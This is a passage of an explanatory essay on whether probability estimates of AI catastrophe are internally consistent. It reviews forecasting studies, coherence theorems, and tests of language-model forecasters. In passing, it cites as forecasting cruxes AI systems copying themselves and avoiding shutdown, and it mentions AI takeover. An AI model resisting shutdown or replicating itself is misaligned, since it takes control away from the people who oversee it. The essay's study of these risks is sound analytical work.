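People often forget that if seeing an indicator would raise their estimate, not seeing it should lower it, and the more likely the indicator was, the larger the drop should be. Someone who gives an indicator a 20% chance of appearing and says "I'd go up to 37% if I saw that, but otherwise I'd stay at 17%" has an implied total of 21%.

#### Sceptics and worriers

Rosenberg and colleagues used indicators to study why people disagree. In April and May 2023, they brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were worried about it. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants read, held discussions online and by video, and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds.

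| Median estimate | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans in over 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

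Neither group moved much towards the other, and many participants didn't attribute their changes to the arguments they heard. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

Disagreement about the arrival of powerful AI doesn't explain the gap between the sceptics and the worried group either. If we treat the medians as one person's views, the risk of catastrophe by 2100 given powerful AI is at most 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the worried group. They disagree about how long AI would take to go far beyond human ability once powerful AI arrives, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

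The sceptics' 0.12% and 30% estimates describe different events, so they need not conflict. The 0.12% is for existential catastrophe, which the study limited to extinction or an almost permanent collapse, while the 30% also covers major falls in population and very low well-being. If the sceptics spread their 30% evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3 percentage points would fall before 2100. They could hold both views if they thought nearly all the severe harms this century would stop short of extinction or collapse.

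One of the best cruxes due to be settled by 2030 was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected one of the top cruxes to close about 5% of the gap between the median pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. The rest depends on later events or on broader differences in outlook. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to doubt theoretical arguments with many steps.

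The averaging rule helps explain why good cruxes are so hard to find. Each person's possible updates must average to zero under their own estimates. If two people agree on how likely an indicator is, learning the result can't bring them closer on average. They must also disagree about how likely it is, as in this invented pair.

| | Worried | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the indicator appears | 60% | 10% |
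| Catastrophe if it appears | 24% | 0.6% |
| Catastrophe if it doesn't | 14% | 0.067% |
| Headline | 20% | 0.12% |

The sceptic expects the worried person to come down to about 15% on average, because the sceptic doubts that the indicator will appear. The worried person expects the sceptic to rise to about 0.4%. If the indicator does appear, the gap between them grows from 20 to 23 percentage points but shrinks from 5.3 to 4.0 in log-odds, so whether they have moved closer to agreement depends on the scale.

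The study didn't cover how the cruxes were related. If METR finds AI seeking power, it is also more likely that AI can build other AI without help. A forecaster who saw both and applied both updates in full would count some of the evidence twice.

#### Conditional trees

The institute developed a method for finding better indicators. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports on interviews with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Interviewers first asked each person for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then asked which events before then would change that estimate, and by how much. Participants therefore gave the headline number first and had to fit their conditional estimates to it, the reverse of the order in Carlsmith's report.

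The interviews produced 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their view of extinction risk. McCaslin and colleagues scored the questions by value of information, which weights the size of each update by how likely it is. An event that would sharply raise a forecaster's estimate of the risk still scores low if it almost certainly won't happen.

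Researchers compared 13 of the new questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average. The best new question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and an ineffectual response, would settle about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction, compared with 0.3% for the best popular question.

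These results come from eight people who spent a minute or less on each question, and most of the experts interviewed were already worried. As in the study of sceptics and worriers, superforecasters learned more from questions about concrete harm, while experts also valued questions about alignment.

The published tree for the experts comes with a complication. To get the risk given each event, McCaslin and colleagues multiplied the group's average headline of 17% by the average factor by which the event would change each expert's estimate. The results needn't average back to 17%. Suppose there are two experts:

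| | Headline | Chance of event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 30% | 50% | 36% (× 1.2) | 24% (× 0.8) |
| Second expert | 4% | 10% | 20% (× 5) | 2.2% (× 0.56) |
| Group, using average factors | 17% | 30% | 53% (× 3.1) | 12% (× 0.68) |

Both experts are consistent, but the group's row implies a total of about 24%. The second expert's factor of 5 started from a risk of only 4%, and the calculation applies it to a much larger number. McCaslin and colleagues warn that the averages can tell "quite a different story" from the individual answers, and they scored each person separately before averaging. Readers checking for consistency should do the same.

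### Changing the parts or the headline

If the headline number is only an impression and the forecaster has good reasons for the component estimates, the forecaster should usually change the headline. Robins did this when Anthropic's experiment changed his mind about alignment by default. The evidence concerned only that claim, so he revised it and recalculated the total.

If a headline number reflects evidence that the estimates behind it leave out, those estimates should change. Robins's 17.42% reflects superforecasters' views, but his probabilities for the individual claims don't. If he really believes the 17.42%, at least one of those probabilities doesn't match his beliefs. He could reach 17.42% by raising the chance that humans stop a dangerous AI from 30% to 83%, or by cutting the chance of AGI by 2040 from 95% to 39%. He probably wouldn't accept either change, but he could make smaller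 changes to several probabilities, and the sceptics' reasons suggest which ones. For example, he gives only a 1% chance that AI won't be a physical threat, whereas the sceptics think it might be hard even for an advanced AI to kill everyone.

Until he makes such changes, he has two answers to some questions, and a government deciding how to prepare for AGI would want to know which one he meant. For example, if doom requires AGI by 2040, as it does in his model, his chance of doom given AGI by then is 44% in the model but 18% based on the headline number.

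Choosing is harder when the forecaster doesn't know where the gap comes from. A forecaster can at least write down the headline, the model and the rule for combining them before calculating anything, so that the result can't influence the rule. They should also publish both totals. A commenter on Robins's first post asked for this, because a reader who saw only 2.76% wouldn't know that the model had produced 31%.

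Forecasts that depend on an indicator can be checked later. A forecaster who has said 37% if the indicator appears and 12% if it doesn't has committed to a new headline number either way. If it appears and they keep their headline at 17%, either they have learned something reassuring in the meantime or the 37% was never their real view. McCaslin and colleagues propose following up from 2030, as their questions begin to resolve, to see whether forecasters update as they said they would.

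## Are consistent estimates more accurate?

A forecaster who reconciles their numbers removes a contradiction, but the new numbers may be no closer to the truth. A theorem does guarantee a certain kind of improvement, and psychologists and computer scientists have tested how much consistency helps on questions with known answers.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem is about scores such as the Brier score, which penalises a probability by the square of its distance from the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a forecast of 60% gets a penalty of 0.4², or 0.16, if the event happens and 0.6², or 0.36, if it doesn't.

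Ruth, the invented forecaster, gave a 5% probability to a catastrophe and 8% to a catastrophe that follows a fast takeoff. The nearest consistent pair is 6.5% for both. The table shows the total penalty for each pair.

| What happens | 5% and 8% | 6.5% and 6.5% |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 0.00890 | 0.00845 |
| Catastrophe after a fast takeoff | 1.74890 | 1.74845 |
| Catastrophe some other way | 0.90890 | 0.87845 |

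The consistent pair has a lower penalty whatever happens. Each pair of probabilities can be plotted as a point on a square. The three possible outcomes are three of the square's corners, and the consistent pairs fill the triangle between them. The penalty is the squared distance from a pair's point to the corner for the actual outcome. Ruth's point lies just outside the triangle, and moving it to the nearest point on the edge brings it closer to all three corners.

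Under any continuous "proper" score, every inconsistent set of forecasts has a consistent replacement with a lower total penalty in every possible outcome. No consistent set can be beaten in this way. A score is proper if people minimise their expected penalty only by stating the probability they believe. For example, someone who believes 60% expects a Brier penalty of 0.24 if they say 60% and 0.2425 if they say 65%. Bruno de Finetti studied the result for squared penalties, and Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved it for all continuous proper scores in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends it to some scores that don't simply add up a separate penalty for each question.

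The philosopher James Joyce argued in 1998 that results of this kind give people a reason to be consistent even if they care only about accuracy. Unlike the Dutch book argument, his argument doesn't require anyone to bet.

But the theorem compares the new forecast only with the one it replaces. A forecaster who gives 90% to both of Ruth's events is consistent, but if there is no catastrophe, their penalty is 1.62, about 180 times Ruth's. The guaranteed gain can also be tiny. Ruth's is 0.00045 in two of the three cases.

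The guarantee also covers only the total penalty, so it doesn't ensure that the headline number improves. If there is no catastrophe, Ruth's headline estimate was better at 5% than at 6.5%. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an election. A forecaster puts the chance that a candidate wins by at least one point at 40% and the chance of a win by at least five points at 50%. The nearest consistent pair is 45% for both. If the correct probabilities are 50% and 40%, both numbers improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the second number improves, but the first was already right and the repair makes it wrong.

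The theorem also doesn't cover the repairs that forecasters usually make. For example, Ruth might trust her 8% and raise her headline estimate to match. Her penalty if there is no catastrophe would then be 0.0128, which is higher than before. She may still have good reasons to raise it, but they have to come from the evidence.

The nearest consistent numbers also depend on which estimates we include. Setting both of Ruth's estimates to 6.5% leaves no chance of a catastrophe after a slower takeoff, although her table puts that chance at 4.6%. If we include the 4.6% and require the probabilities of the two kinds of catastrophe to add up to the headline estimate, the nearest consistent headline estimate is 7.5%.

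### Repairing people's forecasts

In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) tried this kind of repair on probability estimates from 50 British intelligence analysts. The analysts estimated how likely a detained man was to belong to each of four fictional tribes. They knew each tribe's share of the population, and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. Assuming the characteristics were independent within each tribe, the correct probabilities were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

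The analysts' probabilities for the four tribes should have added up to 100%. Their totals averaged 154% in one group and 177% in another, which had just learned a method that intelligence agencies recommend for comparing hypotheses. When the same analysts judged only whether the man came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, their two probabilities added up to about 100%.

Mandel and colleagues replaced each analyst's answers with the nearest set that added up to 100%. For example, answers of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% would become 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This cut the average error from 23 percentage points to 15. Averaging all 50 analysts' adjusted answers cut the error to 9 points.

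These are large gains, but the repair worked just as well on random numbers. Answers drawn at random had an average error of 33 points, which fell to 21 after the repair, making them more accurate than the analysts' original answers. Someone who knew nothing and gave each tribe 25% would have had an average error of 13.5 points, less than the typical analyst's after repair. Much of the improvement came from lowering totals that were far too high, so it is weak evidence of what the analysts knew. Averaging gave better evidence of knowledge, because the analysts' average answers ranked the tribes more accurately as the groups got larger, while averages of random answers didn't.

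Another approach is to give consistent people more weight in a group average. Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, combined this weighting with repair and improved on a simple average by up to 30%. Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, later reanalysed the data, which came from two experiments in which 58 psychology students judged statements on 60 topics. For example, the students gave probabilities that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he wasn't, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. To isolate the effect of weighting, Collins and colleagues repaired everyone's answers first. Weighting then cut the average error by up to 21.4%.

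Weighting helped most in the experiment that separated related statements with about 60 other topics. A student who knows that Armstrong was first on the moon will give 100%, 0% and 100% to the statements about Armstrong, Aldrin and either man, and will be consistent without trying. A student who is guessing will probably forget their earlier answers and contradict them. When the related statements came one after another, students could make their answers add up without knowing anything about the moon landing, so consistency was a weaker sign of knowledge.

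Collins and colleagues found a larger gain, up to 38.0%, in a task that gave 2,858 people some of the probabilities for a fictional turtle population and asked them to work out the rest. Consistency was almost the same as accuracy in this task because the right answers followed from the numbers supplied.

Weighting people by consistency can also reduce accuracy. Four people in the turtle experiments answered 50% to every question, which happened to be consistent, and in large groups, strongly favoring consistent people sometimes gave these four most of the weight. People who are confidently mistaken can be consistent too. The students' consistency on other topics was a poor predictor of their accuracy on a given topic. For the intelligence analysts, weighting by consistency was slightly less accurate than a simple average.

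The evidence from real forecasts is more encouraging. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* tested weighted repair on nearly half a million estimates that about 16,000 people made about events in the 2008 American presidential election, and the weights improved accuracy. Collins and colleagues also cite research in which superforecasters did better than other forecasters on tests of logical consistency.

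### Testing language models

Language models will answer thousands of related questions without tiring or remembering what they said before, which makes them good subjects for these tests. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, treated a model's probabilities as prices and measured how much profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. If a model gives *p* to an event and *q* to its complement, the profit is

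−2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)]

The inconsistency score is zero when *p* and *q* add up to 1. For 50% and 60%, it is about 0.01, the threshold the researchers used for failing a check. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, failed this check on more than half of the questions.

Paleka and colleagues ran ten consistency checks on forecasters built from eight models, then compared the violations with Brier scores on questions that had since resolved. The table gives the range of correlations across two sets of questions and two ways of measuring violations. A positive number means more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

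| Check | Correlation with forecasting error |
|---|---|
| Two-step chain: P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.69 to 0.92 |
| Three-step chain | 0.69 to 0.78 |
| Law of total probability | −0.11 to 0.77 |
| Event and complement sum to 1 | −0.36 to 0.67 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.49 to 0.85 |

Consistency with the chain rule, the test for step-by-step estimates like Carlsmith's, was the best predictor of accuracy. Consistency with the law of total probability, the test for takeoff scenarios, was a poor predictor on three of the four measures. These correlations come from a small number of forecasters, and they arise partly because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

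Paleka and colleagues made GPT-4o-mini's forecasts more consistent, but no more accurate overall. Their version adjusted its forecasts to remove the trader's profit, which improved consistency on the checks it adjusted for, but not reliably on others. They point out that a forecaster could pass several checks by answering 50% to every question.

Newer models still vary in how consistent their forecasts are. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most of the models it tested did very well on two simple checks, one for mutually exclusive outcomes and one for outcomes that imply others. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) used a broader measure, based on the guaranteed profit a bettor could make from inconsistent forecasts, and found large differences between recent models. One open-weight model's forecasts were less consistent when they covered more days or more financial assets.

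Potash tested the law of total probability in seven models in October 2026. In one example, three sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close, and the model sees each source's track record. One question asks for the probability that the plant closes. Others ask for the probability that one of the sources, a newspaper, is careful, and for the probability of closure if it is careful and if it is careless. The model answers each question separately, without seeing its other answers. The correct answers fit together:

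0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Because every question has a correct answer, Potash could measure accuracy as well as consistency.

| Model | Mean residual | Correlation of residual with error | Decomposition closer than direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.62 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.53 | 40% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 47% |
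| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.49 | 49% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 44% |

The residuals are absolute values, and the two smallest averages are less than 2 percentage points. The models were nearly perfect when the question supplied all the numbers for a simple calculation. They did worse on verbal evidence and claims with several parts, where Haiku's mean residual rose to 0.80.

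Within every model, larger residuals went with larger errors. Direct answers were on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth, depending on the model, on questions with residuals above 0.5 as on questions with residuals of 0.1 or less. Potash notes that part of this link is automatic, because if two answers to the same question are 1.0 apart in log-odds, at least one must be at least 0.5 from the truth. But a small residual doesn't guarantee a small error, since both answers can be wrong by the same amount. Gemini and GLM had the same mean residual, but Gemini's average error was 0.73 and GLM's was 0.41.

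The last column shows that adding up a model's answers for the separate cases gave a better estimate than its direct answer less than half the time. The result also depended on the model. On questions with residuals above 0.5, the sum was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini and 28% for Haiku. So a forecaster whose headline estimate differs from their implied total shouldn't assume that the implied total is more accurate.

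Yuan and colleagues had more success by looking at the reasons behind each forecast. They used GPT-5.1 with web search to answer questions from a public forecasting benchmark, along with related questions written by an AI. A smaller model, trained on past questions, then read all the forecasts with their reasoning and revised the forecasts together.

| Method | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Revise using the forecasts and their reasoning | 9.3% better |
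| Average ten separate forecasts | 6.6% better |
| Move to the nearest consistent numbers | 2.8% better |
| Revise using the forecasts without their reasoning | 2.7% better |
| Ask a language model to reconcile them without training | 4.0% worse |

The last method made the forecasts less accurate even though it removed every contradiction, and the first did best despite leaving some. This suggests that a contradiction is most useful as a prompt to reread the reasons for both numbers.

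### From quiz questions to catastrophes

None of these studies involved a one-off catastrophe, and the reasons consistency helped only partly apply to AI risk. The students who knew about the moon landing were consistent because they knew the answer, but nobody knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The people in the turtle experiments had all the numbers they needed, whereas forecasters of AI risk have to supply their own.

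Published estimates also resemble those from the experiment that presented related statements one after another. Carlsmith's reviewers saw all six premises together, and some calculated their headline estimate by multiplying their answers. Weighting the reviewers by consistency would mainly penalise Kokotajlo for reporting his overall impression instead. The average headline estimate of the nine reviewers with complete answers is 13.6%, and it falls to 7.2% without him. Nothing in the studies suggests that such a large change would make the average more accurate.

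The minimum error still applies if we assume that the evidence supports one right probability. Kokotajlo's headline and implied total are 0.88 apart in log-odds, so at least one of them must be off by 0.44 or more. His headline of 65% and Carlsmith's original 5% are 3.6 apart, so at least one of those must be off by 1.8 or more. Their disagreement therefore implies a much larger minimum error than Kokotajlo's inconsistency does, and that error could be Carlsmith's, even though his residual is almost zero.

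Waiting for the outcome won't provide much evidence about which estimates are more accurate. Nobody could score the forecasts after human extinction, and survival would be only weak evidence for the lower estimates. Suppose one forecaster puts the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.38% and another puts it at 25%. The first gives survival a probability of 99.6% and the second gives it 75%, so survival would support the first forecast over the second by a likelihood ratio of only about 4 to 3.

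One way round this is to forecast smaller disasters. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Philip Tetlock in which AI forecasters predict harms from AI that range from a thousand deaths to the death of a tenth of humanity. The smaller losses are observable, so people can score those forecasts. The AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050, and the chance of a catastrophe of that size from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%. These figures are consistent with one another. A good record on small accidents would be some evidence for the larger estimates, but an AI takeover might not follow the same pattern as earlier accidents.

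### Are the numbers baseless?

Some critics think checking such estimates for consistency misses the point, because the estimates have no foundation. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that the odds of dying in a plane crash come from a century of safety records, but AI has never caused an extinction, so even a better method would have no data to use. She quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who say that forecasters of this risk "aren’t drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches more credible than anyone else's. In her view, people trust the numbers because of who states them, and averaging them only produces another baseless number.

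In the study of intelligence analysts, adjusting estimates to make them consistent improved the accuracy of random numbers too, so passing a consistency check can't show that an estimate rests on knowledge. Averaging the analysts' answers did bring out real information, but the researchers could tell only by comparing the results with the correct probabilities, which nobody knows for AI catastrophe.

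The argument applies equally to low estimates, though. If Hubinger's "more than 10%" is a hunch, so is the superforecasters' 0.38%, and the lack of a record of past extinctions is no evidence that the risk is small. The argument also applies less well to some parts of an estimate than to the whole, because researchers can observe how quickly AI improves and whether AI systems try to avoid shutdown, even if they disagree about what these observations imply.

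Harford is less dismissive of the danger but doubts that exchanging P(doom) figures is a useful way to discuss it. He points out that people make predictions for many reasons besides accuracy, including small talk, attention and reputation. Even an accurate forecast may not help. He describes a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't think seriously about what form the computing would take. Much of it went into laptops and game consoles. A headline estimate has the same weakness, since a 10% risk from terrorists using AI calls for different precautions from a 10% risk of AI takeover. This is a good reason to ask for scenario estimates as well.

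The usual reply to the sceptics is that people have to make decisions about AI anyway, and that those decisions depend on how likely a catastrophe is. Harford accepts that forecasts can improve decisions when data are plentiful, while Karvetski and colleagues argue that decision-makers need expert judgment when relevant data are scarce.

Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and halve the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. Going by expected cost alone, the rule is worth adopting if the risk is above 0.2%, because

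0.2% × ½ × $10 trillion = $10 billion

A government that accepts these figures but rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the risk were below 0.2%, even if nobody states a number. The government doesn't need a precise estimate to decide, because people who put the risk at 1% and at 20% could agree to adopt the rule, and so could a sceptic who won't name a figure but thinks the risk is probably above 0.2%.

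If the rule cost $500 billion, the threshold would be 10%. The rule would then be too expensive at Ruth's headline estimate of 5% but worth the money at her implied total of 12.6%, so she would have to decide which number she believes.
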